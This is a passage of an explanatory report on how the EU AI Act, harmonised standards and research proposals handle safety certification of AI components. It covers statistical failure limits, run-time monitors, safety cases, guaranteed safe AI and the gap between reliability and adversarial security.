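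The chlorine optimiser in the water plant is a borderline case. It is meant to set the dose efficiently, but its failure could poison people, so it seems to meet the failure test. However, one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without adding duties, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but aren't needed for it to function. A water-pressure monitor fits that description, but an optimiser that runs the dosing pump does not. A supplier could argue either way until the Commission or a court settles the question. Having an operator approve each dose would not change the answer because, Mondaq reports, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems and do not exempt a system for having it.

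### Why cars, aircraft and trains are separate

The Act's first annex divides product laws into two groups. The high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the assessor checks these requirements along with the product's other safety requirements. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains. For these, the Act classifies the AI system but leaves nearly all the requirements to the product's own law, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

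Legislators wanted to avoid interfering with existing authorities and approval procedures. A car's automated braking, for example, must pass type approval, partly under UN rules that countries outside the EU also apply. If the Act applied directly, the manufacturer would have to meet a second set of rules for the same brakes.

The disadvantage is that the requirements apply to these products only once they are written into the other law. Under the amendment, this is expected to happen "in due course". The amendment also adds a clause to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation under which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components. This is a weaker duty than applying them, so aviation may end up with somewhat different requirements. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 came before the amendment and responded to the original Act.

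### What a provider has to do

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measure used, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, for instance through backups or a fail-safe mode. If it keeps learning in service, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. The optimiser that learned to treat a dirty analyser's readings as normal had a similar problem.

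The security part of Article 15 is unusually specific. It covers poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and adversarial inputs such as altered road signs, which IEC 62443 does not address.

Three other articles support these requirements:

- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
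- **Article 10** requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the provider has to enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

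None of these articles sets a failure rate. Article 9 comes closest by requiring the provider to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has chosen beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. One company might accept one missed detection in 1,000 and its competitor only one in 100,000, and both could comply if they can justify their figures as appropriate. By the $3/T$ rule, the first company would need 3,000 faultless trials and the second 300,000, so the company with the stricter threshold has to do a hundred times as much testing.

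### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National members comment and vote in a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a second, formal vote before publication. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

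That reference gives companies a presumption of conformity. If a company follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but then they must demonstrate compliance themselves.

Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists most of the committee's standards. The most relevant ones are:

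| Document | What it deals with | Article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management: the provider's procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale | 17 | Reference published in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Finding, reducing and accepting risks | 9 | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Protection against attacks, including those specific to AI | 15 | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
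| prEN 18281 | How to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development |

The committee is well behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025 but went more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided as an exceptional measure to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then address enquiry comments in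 the next version. This saves months, but the first version could contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

EN 18286 was the first of these standards to be referenced in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, and the Commission announced the reference on 19 October (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The resulting presumption of conformity covers only the quality-management duties in Article 17, which concern how a provider organises its work (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). It does not extend to the accuracy, robustness or security of the provider's product.

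International standards offer developers some technical help. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) screened 886 standards for an EU-funded project on safety-critical AI and selected for close study the two parts of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. The second part deals with formal methods like those used on ACAS Xu. Following these standards gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

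ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, announced the AI security standard EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems through 13 principles, which cover the whole life of a system, from design to the disposal of its data and model. Developers have to assess threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test before release, and monitor the system in use. The standard covers security more completely than most AI frameworks do, but it is not one of the standards requested for the Act, because the Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC for those.

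A high-risk system also counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and meets that law's essential requirements. The first European standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act was published on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). This avoids duplicate work, but it could leave a security gap if assessors concentrate on passwords and software updates and neglect adversarial inputs.

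### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because the standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance involved, at a much higher cost than expected.

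The delay can last much longer for an individual product. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. If a company sells the first unit of an AI lift-door controller in July 2028, it can keep selling identical controllers for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares manufacturers from reworking old designs, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a model. It is unclear whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant design change.

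### Machinery that learns

The EU has had a separate safety law for factory machines for decades. The latest version, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance and signs the declaration without outside help. For a short list of products, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

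The regulation also bars a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and range of movement. The system must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies. The status of a network with frozen weights is less clear, since its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. Excluding it would follow the ordinary meaning of the word, but the legislators were also concerned about AI's opacity and dependence on data, which are problems for frozen networks too.

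The 2026 amendment leaves this rule in place but changes where the other AI requirements come from. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B, alongside cars and aircraft. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Articles 9 to 15, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act and get the same presumption of conformity.

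### A presence detector from classification to certificate

Suppose a company makes a camera system for an unfenced robot arm. A neural network detects people and stops the arm when someone comes too close.

The detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. It is part of a machine, and the Machinery Regulation puts it on one of two lists. If its network counts as self-evolving, it is on the first list and a notified body must assess it. Otherwise it is on the second, which includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard for learned detectors seems to exist yet. The company therefore needs a notified body in either case. The detector is also high-risk under the AI Act, because the Commission's draft guidelines and the amendment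 both make clear that the option of self-assessment doesn't remove that status.

The company then lists the hazards. The network might miss a person who is kneeling, carrying a large box or standing half behind a pallet. Workers might cover the camera to keep the robot from stopping, which is foreseeable misuse. The training and test images have to include these situations and show the lighting and work clothes found in the factories that will buy the system.

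The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for failures, but robot safety standards have long required about SIL 2 for functions that stop a robot, which means at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose someone enters the danger zone ten times an hour. After 30,000 independent entries without a miss, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the network misses at most one entry in 10,000. That would still allow one miss every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit. To demonstrate the limit by testing with the same confidence, the company would need 30 million independent entries without a miss.

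The SIL 2 rate applies to random hardware failures, while a network's misses are systematic, but the notified body will probably still ask why a miss would not injure anyone. A sensible answer is to add a conventional laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything comes within a metre, and to use the network to slow the arm earlier. The scanner then provides the SIL 2 function. The network is still a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries, but an injury now requires both to fail. TS 22440, the planned functional-safety series for AI, is meant to help engineers with designs like this.

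For robustness, the arm stops if the image freezes or goes dark. For security, the company restricts access to the camera and the update system, and tests whether a printed pattern on a shirt can hide its wearer from the network. Nobody can approve each stop in the fraction of a second available, so human oversight consists mainly of an emergency stop, a display of what the detector sees, and regular tests with a person or a dummy.

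The company sends its design, risk analysis and test results to the notified body, which also examines a sample. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a type-examination certificate. The company then makes sure every unit matches the approved type, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. If the company later retrains the network, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the certificate is still valid.

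The certificate shows that an independent assessor found the evidence sufficient on the day of issue, but it doesn't include the rate at which the detector misses people. A factory owner who wants that figure has to look in the instructions and check whether the test conditions resemble those in the factory.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object most strongly to the lack of numerical thresholds, because a regulator can hardly enforce an "appropriate" level of accuracy that nobody has defined. Defenders can reasonably reply that a single number in the Act would be too strict for some products and too lax for others, since the Act covers everything from toys to power grids. Regulators could still set a threshold for each type of product, as the SILs do for safety functions, and some researchers propose that they set statistical thresholds in this way.

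Self-assessment is a more serious weakness for infrastructure. A provider of an AI safety component for a water plant or power grid assesses its own system, with no notified body involved. It may also decide that the system is not high-risk, despite its being on the Act's list of high-risk uses, if it documents its reasons and registers the system. An AI system that protects a city's water supply may therefore get no outside assessment, although the detector on a single robot does. The Act's drafters limited outside assessment at first because, they argued, few assessors outside product safety had the necessary experience. Authorities can still demand the documents and impose fines, but they would usually do so after something had gone wrong, and a contaminated water supply can harm thousands of people at once.

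Companies have had to wait for the late standards, and the way the committee works has also drawn criticism. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, according to Mavroyiannos and colleagues. Questions about the committee's transparency rules and the range of experts on it were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because the standards will in practice determine what "appropriate" means, and no elected body votes on them as it does on the Act.

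The Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission also wants to widen participation, make standards under EU law free to read, and clarify when it can use "common specifications" in place of a late standard. Four years would still be slow for AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal.

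Manufacturers complain most about overlapping laws. A group of member states led by Germany wanted to move every product in Section A to Section B, so that each company would deal only with its own product's law. Negotiations broke down over this in April 2026, and the agreement in May moved only machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. For the remaining products, the Commission can waive individual AI Act requirements where the product's law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

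The manufacturers are right that assessing one lift twice would be wasteful, but the Act already lets a single assessor check both sets of requirements together. Moving a product to Section B also has a drawback, because its AI requirements then depend on how carefully the Commission rewrites another law. Machinery will be the first case to show whether the protection stays the same after such a move.

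## Proposals for certifying AI components

The certificate for the robot's presence detector would not include the rate at which the detector misses people. Researchers have made four main proposals for certificates that would give buyers and regulators more to go on. Suppose the AI component is a network that detects people and obstacles in front of a driverless shuttle bus. An assessor could certify something different under each proposal:

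| Proposal | What the assessor would certify |
|---|---|
| Statistical certification | In the stated conditions, the network misses at most one person in 10,000, with 99% confidence |
| Run-time monitor | If the network gives a dangerous command, a separately checked program stops the shuttle, except with a stated small probability |
| Safety case | The argument that the shuttle is acceptably safe has no known unanswered objection that would change the decision |
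| Guaranteed safe AI | The shuttle provably avoids collisions, as long as the mathematical model of the shuttle and the street is accurate |

### Setting and testing a failure limit

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification process to address the AI Act's lack of set failure rates. First, a public authority sets $\delta$, the highest acceptable failure probability, and $\varepsilon$, the range of input variations the certificate covers, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then tests whether the network's failure probability is at most $\delta$. The test does not require access to the network's weights.

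The first stage is a political decision. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. No major jurisdiction has made such a decision for AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first in a list of ten gaps.

An authority could also divide the limit among causes of failure. Suppose the shuttle's network is allowed to miss one person in 10,000. If glare affects 5% of images, allowing one miss in 1,000 under glare uses half of the limit. If a scratched lens affects 1% of images, allowing two misses in 1,000 uses another fifth. That leaves three misses in 100,000 for ordinary sensor noise, which affects every image.

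The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many random variations of it, and records the network's highest confidence score for a wrong label on each variation. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would misclassify a variation. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results, and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

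Levy and Perl suggest a limit of $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence and point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give it. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2}$$

images. The simple rule for a test run without failures requires only $\ln 100/\delta$:

| Limit $\delta$ | Images by Hoeffding's inequality | Images by the rule for failure-free runs |
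|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 230 million | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 4.6 billion |

The method is therefore practical for modest limits but wholly impractical for the aviation target. Levy and Perl also define their $10^{-9}$ limit per hour of operation, while RoMA measures failures per image. At ten images a second, the limit per image would have to be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ if every error counted toward the hourly limit.

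The normal curve is another weak point. A probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the mean, but the most extreme of 1,000 random variations is usually only a little over three away, so nobody can use such a sample to check whether the curve is accurate that far out. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours, and its results differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times the aviation target.

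The procedure also starts only from images that the network gets right, so a network that misses one pedestrian in 20 in clear images could still score well. A certificate would therefore have to state the ordinary error rate as well. Levy and Perl use an emergency-braking system as their case study but report no measurements, so the complete procedure remains untested.

A certificate with a public limit is much easier to check than a statement that accuracy is "appropriate", because another laboratory can repeat the test and show whether the developer was wrong. Many components don't need a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ if something else catches their mistakes.

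### Counting evidence from before the test

A developer usually has some reason to think a system is safe before testing it on the road. Bayesian inference combines such prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in every detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as an assessor's 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. It considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

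Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to the question Kalra and Paddock had asked about driverless cars. Let $g$ be the design goal, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the cars meet it, and $p$ the death rate the company wants to claim, with $p$ above $g$. To have confidence $c$ in the claim, the company needs approximately

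$$n = \frac{1}{p-g}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta)\,c}{\theta\,(1-c)}$$

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $g$ at a hundredth of that, and $c$ at 95%. They give the first and third results below, and the others follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed to claim they are as safe as people |
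|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles correspond to a prior confidence of about 50%. The main objection, shown in the last row, is that a company that is confident enough beforehand needs no test at all. The method also can't support any claim better than the design goal, however far the cars drive.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, such as one that stops the car. This is reasonable if an outsider checks the evidence. The method also penalizes unjustified optimism. If the lowest conceivable death rate is set at $10^{-15}$ per mile, as in the paper, a single death would by the same theorem raise the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. A death would be extremely unlikely if the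 cars were that safe, so it counts heavily against the prior.

The calculation treats each mile as an independent test, but a car that drives the same street every day is partly repeating one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this correlation and finds, surprisingly, that confidence can approach certainty after some failures. This is probably because a perfect record could come from one easy test repeated many times, while a few scattered failures suggest that the tests differed.

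Records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

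### What survives distribution shift

Levy and Perl concede that a certificate becomes invalid if conditions in service differ materially from those in the test. If engineers know how often unfamiliar conditions occur, they can still save part of the claim. Suppose a share $s$ of inputs comes from conditions that the test left out. If the network fails on all of them, its overall failure rate is

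$$(1-s)\,\delta + s$$

If a component is certified to fail on at most one in 10,000 images, but 1% of the images it processes in use show snow and nobody tested it on snow, the guaranteed limit is only about one failure in 100, because the component could fail on every image with snow.

A certificate is more robust if it gives a separate failure rate for each condition. Suppose the shuttle's network misses one person in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. In a city where it rains heavily 1% of the time, the average is about two in 10,000. Where it rains heavily 20% of the time, the average is about ten times higher. An engineer who knows both rates can calculate this before the shuttle moves there.

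Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimating an AI component's failure rate in each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. If the situation is uncertain, the method divides the observation among the possible ones. When applied to an object detector trained on road scenes, the method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

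The drawback is that the developer needs separate evidence for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight situations, but ten produce 1,024. At 3,000 failure-free tests per situation, the developer would then need about three million tests to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 in every situation. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work.

### A monitor around the network

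A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked program that examines each of the network's commands and takes over when the system is about to leave safe limits. A developer who uses one doesn't have to show that the network is nearly perfect. Salako and Muhammad use a three-part version for cars: a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that approves or rejects its commands, and a fallback that brings the car to a safe state.

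Suppose the shuttle's network chooses the speed, while a separate sensor measures the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle. The brakes take $t = 0.2$ seconds to respond and slow the shuttle by $a = 5$ metres per second every second. From a speed $v$, the stopping distance is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is 12 metres at 10 metres per second. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates whether the shuttle could still stop if it carried out the network's command for another tenth of a second. If the network wants to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the shuttle will first travel about 1 metre and then need 12.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the command if the obstacle is at least 13.5 metres away, and otherwise brakes. It returns control to the network only when the distance is comfortably larger, so that control does not switch back and forth.

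The monitor needs no information about how the network reached its decision. Its program is short enough to prove correct, and it always acts early enough for braking to prevent a collision.

### When the monitor may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby extend their multiplication for a complex and a simple channel to monitors. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command on one demand in 1,000, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any flaw that could make it miss such a command. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most

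$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$$

This figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. There is a 99.9% chance that the monitor never misses a dangerous command, and a 0.1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. Whichever case is true applies to every shuttle with the same monitor.

The result assumes that testers measured the network's failure rate under the conditions of use, that the fallback works, and that the two parts share no sensors or mistaken requirements. Any chance that the brakes fail must be added to the result. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for failures from such shared causes, which makes the bound approximately $C + 10^{-6}$. For two-channel systems they suggest $10^{-5}$ as a cautious value of $C$, which gives $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, 11 times the bound without $C$. They think careful design can make $C$ much smaller for a monitor.

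Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a simple program with a thorough formal proof has between a one in 100 and a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. They quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for uncertain assessors. An assessor who is 95% sure of one figure and 90% sure of another can be at least 85% sure of their product.

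Littlewood and Rushby cite a recommendation in aviation guidelines under which a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can meet Level A requirements. The draft standard limits learned components to Level C, so this design could allow their use in critical functions, but EASA does not currently let a monitor reduce the level required of the main channel.

### Monitors that check the wrong thing

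A perfect monitor is useful only if it checks the right condition. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer controlling fuel transfer generated the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

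False alarms can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor, working as designed, had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

For the shuttle, an unnecessary stop is usually harmless unless someone is following too closely or a standing passenger falls. The rate of false alarms is difficult to measure because once the shuttle has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad recommend simulating what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, though the estimated rate then depends on the simulator.

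### Perception

The monitor in the shuttle example relies heavily on the distance sensor. The most serious limit on run-time monitors arises when a component has to do something like recognise a vehicle on a runway in a camera image. No simple program can check the answer, because any program that could would make the network unnecessary.

Designers can sometimes give a component an easier task than recognising objects. A shuttle has to stop for both a child and a bin, so a laser scanner doesn't need to tell them apart. If no such sensor is available, designers can add a second network that detects unfamiliar images. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyses a system that brakes if either the main network or such a detector gives a warning. If the main network misses 1% of hazards and the detector catches 90% of those, the system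 misses 0.1%. But if the detector also gives a false warning in 2% of harmless situations, the system will brake unnecessarily in at least 2% of them. Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication doesn't apply here, because the detector is also a learned component.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a design for driverless freight trains with two different obstacle detectors. The researchers propose testing whether the detectors rely on statistically independent parts of the image, and multiplying their error rates if they do. They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can still cause both to fail. The test is a sensible way to look for shared weaknesses, but some obstacles could still be hard for both detectors even if they rely on different pixels.

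### Safety cases and the search for defeaters

A safety case connects different kinds of evidence. The shuttle's developer might claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on a certain route, and divide that claim into smaller ones about the network, the monitor, the brakes and the supervising staff. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or a proof, and a reason why that evidence is sufficient. Conservative Bayesian inference can supply some of the evidence, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows for the failure rate of driverless vehicles.

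The strongest objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the system approved and tend to collect evidence in its favour. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise by people who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

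Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed *Assurance 2.0* to counter this bias. Salako and Muhammad summarise it as a call for more rigorous and continuous assurance, with explicit treatment of "defeaters". A defeater is a reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the shuttle, reviewers might object that the test images all came from one summer, that the distance sensor can't detect a glass door, or that wet leaves double the stopping distance. The developer must answer each defeater with evidence, change the design, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it. The case is ready when no known defeater would change the decision.

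Giving reviewers credit for finding problems is a real improvement, but they can't show that they have found them all, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for work may not look very hard. Doubts also add up over a long argument. If it has 20 steps and the assessor has a 1% doubt about each, the total doubt can be as high as 20%. Suppose the argument supports a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, but the true rate is $10^{-4}$ if any step is wrong. With 20% doubt, the average rate is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, almost all of it from the chance that a step is wrong. This is a good reason for nuclear regulators to limit the reliability that can be claimed, as they do.

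### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to replace most of the safety argument with a proof. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The AI that produces a plan can be large and untrusted because it must also produce the proof, which a small program can check.

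For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid, with a proof that the probability of an overload stays below one in a million per day. Operators would use the schedule only if the proof was correct.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. If the grid model leaves out 20,000 heating controllers from one supplier, a faulty update to them could overload the real grid even though the proof holds in the model. People are even harder to model because no known equations describe their behaviour. Someone also has to define harm precisely, and an AI system that searches for plans may find one that causes harm the definition doesn't cover. Supporters reply that a model can include ranges of possible behaviour instead of one prediction, and that a monitor can switch to a fallback when measurements leave those ranges. The monitor works for surprises that develop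 slowly enough to detect, but wider ranges make it harder to prove that useful plans are safe.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme set out to build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof checking. It also planned to develop the AI that would use them, but ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of that work in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme's director expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary capabilities soon.

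ARIA then expanded the work on tools. Nora Ammann has replaced David Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. ARIA's examples of this work include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. A further call for proposals had a deadline of 31 October 2026.

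These fields are the easiest to model, because chips and programming languages have exact rules. Success there would be valuable, especially for monitors and the barriers around AI agents, but it wouldn't resolve the critics' doubts about modelling streets or hospitals. Dalrymple has also become less optimistic about reliability. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to assume AI systems are reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time", so controlling the harm is the next best option.

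### The system-safety objection

Some safety engineers think much of this work focuses on the wrong problem. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, later argued that many accidents happen without any component failing. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs, touchdown sensors and software each behaved as designed, but the legs probably jolted the sensors as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

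*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023; posted to a research archive in June 2026) applies this view to AI. Khlaaf argues that hardware safety methods assume parts fail at random, so they are unsuited to design flaws and to behaviour that emerges only in the whole system. She also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its designers intended, because the intention itself can cause harm. For instance, a driverless car may be required to get into the correct lane for a turn. It could meet that requirement while forcing other drivers to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply, so it needs a separate safety requirement not to do so.

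Leveson instead proposes starting from the accidents to be prevented and examining every control action in the system, including those taken by people. For the shuttle's braking command, engineers would ask what happens if the monitor doesn't brake, brakes when it shouldn't, brakes too early or too late, or releases the brakes too soon. Asking what happens if it brakes when it shouldn't might reveal that a bus follows two metres behind the shuttle on part of the route, which a failure rate for the network would not show.

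The objection is correct, and the A340 and the driverless-car crashes support it, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring failure rates. A hazard analysis can show that the shuttle needs a monitor without showing whether the monitor will have to act once a year or once an hour. Khlaaf rates hazards by both severity and likelihood, and someone has to estimate the likelihood. It makes sense to use hazard analysis to decide what to measure before taking the measurements.

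### Re-certification after an update

Levy and Perl would test each new version of the model by repeating the sampling against the same limits, which is quick because the test runs automatically. But repeating the test gives unsafe versions more chances to pass. If each unsafe version has a 1% chance of passing and a developer submits 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The assessor should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more confidence each time, and test each version on images the developer hasn't seen.

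Evidence from actual driving is harder to replace. Salako and Muhammad describe research on carrying over part of an old version's record when there is good reason to believe the new version is an improvement. For a retrained network, that belief needs strong support. Developers can also release a new version in stages, so that early failures harm few people. By the $3/T$ rule, after 30,000 hours without an accident, the expected number of accidents in the next 1,000 hours is at most 0.1. Each further stretch without an accident justifies a larger release.

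A simple monitor has a big advantage here because its proof remains valid if engineers retrain only the network. Until they have tested the new network, they could assume that it fails on one demand in ten, and the bound would still be $10^{-4}$ plus the probability of common-cause failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that a new network can also make different mistakes, which an imperfect safety subsystem may handle less well. Engineers must therefore retest the monitor unless it is perfect.

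When an AI component is updated, the developer has to find every claim in the safety case that depended on the old version and rerun any proofs. Medical device manufacturers can already agree with the FDA in advance on the tests for an update, through its change control plans.

### Why a reliability certificate does not cover security

Khlaaf describes safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. A simple calculation shows that the difference can be large, even when the attacker makes only the same small changes as the test.

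Suppose a classifier adds up a million brightness values from an image, changing any value by one step moves the total by one point, and the correct answer leads by 10,000 points. If a tester moves every value one step at random, most of the changes cancel out. The total typically moves by about 1,000 points, and the probability that it moves far enough to change the answer is less than $10^{-21}$. The classifier would easily meet a failure probability limit of $10^{-9}$. But an attacker who knows which direction to move each value can change the answer by moving just over 10,000 of them, about 1% of the image, by one step each. Real networks are more complicated, but attacks that use the network's weights exploit the same effect.

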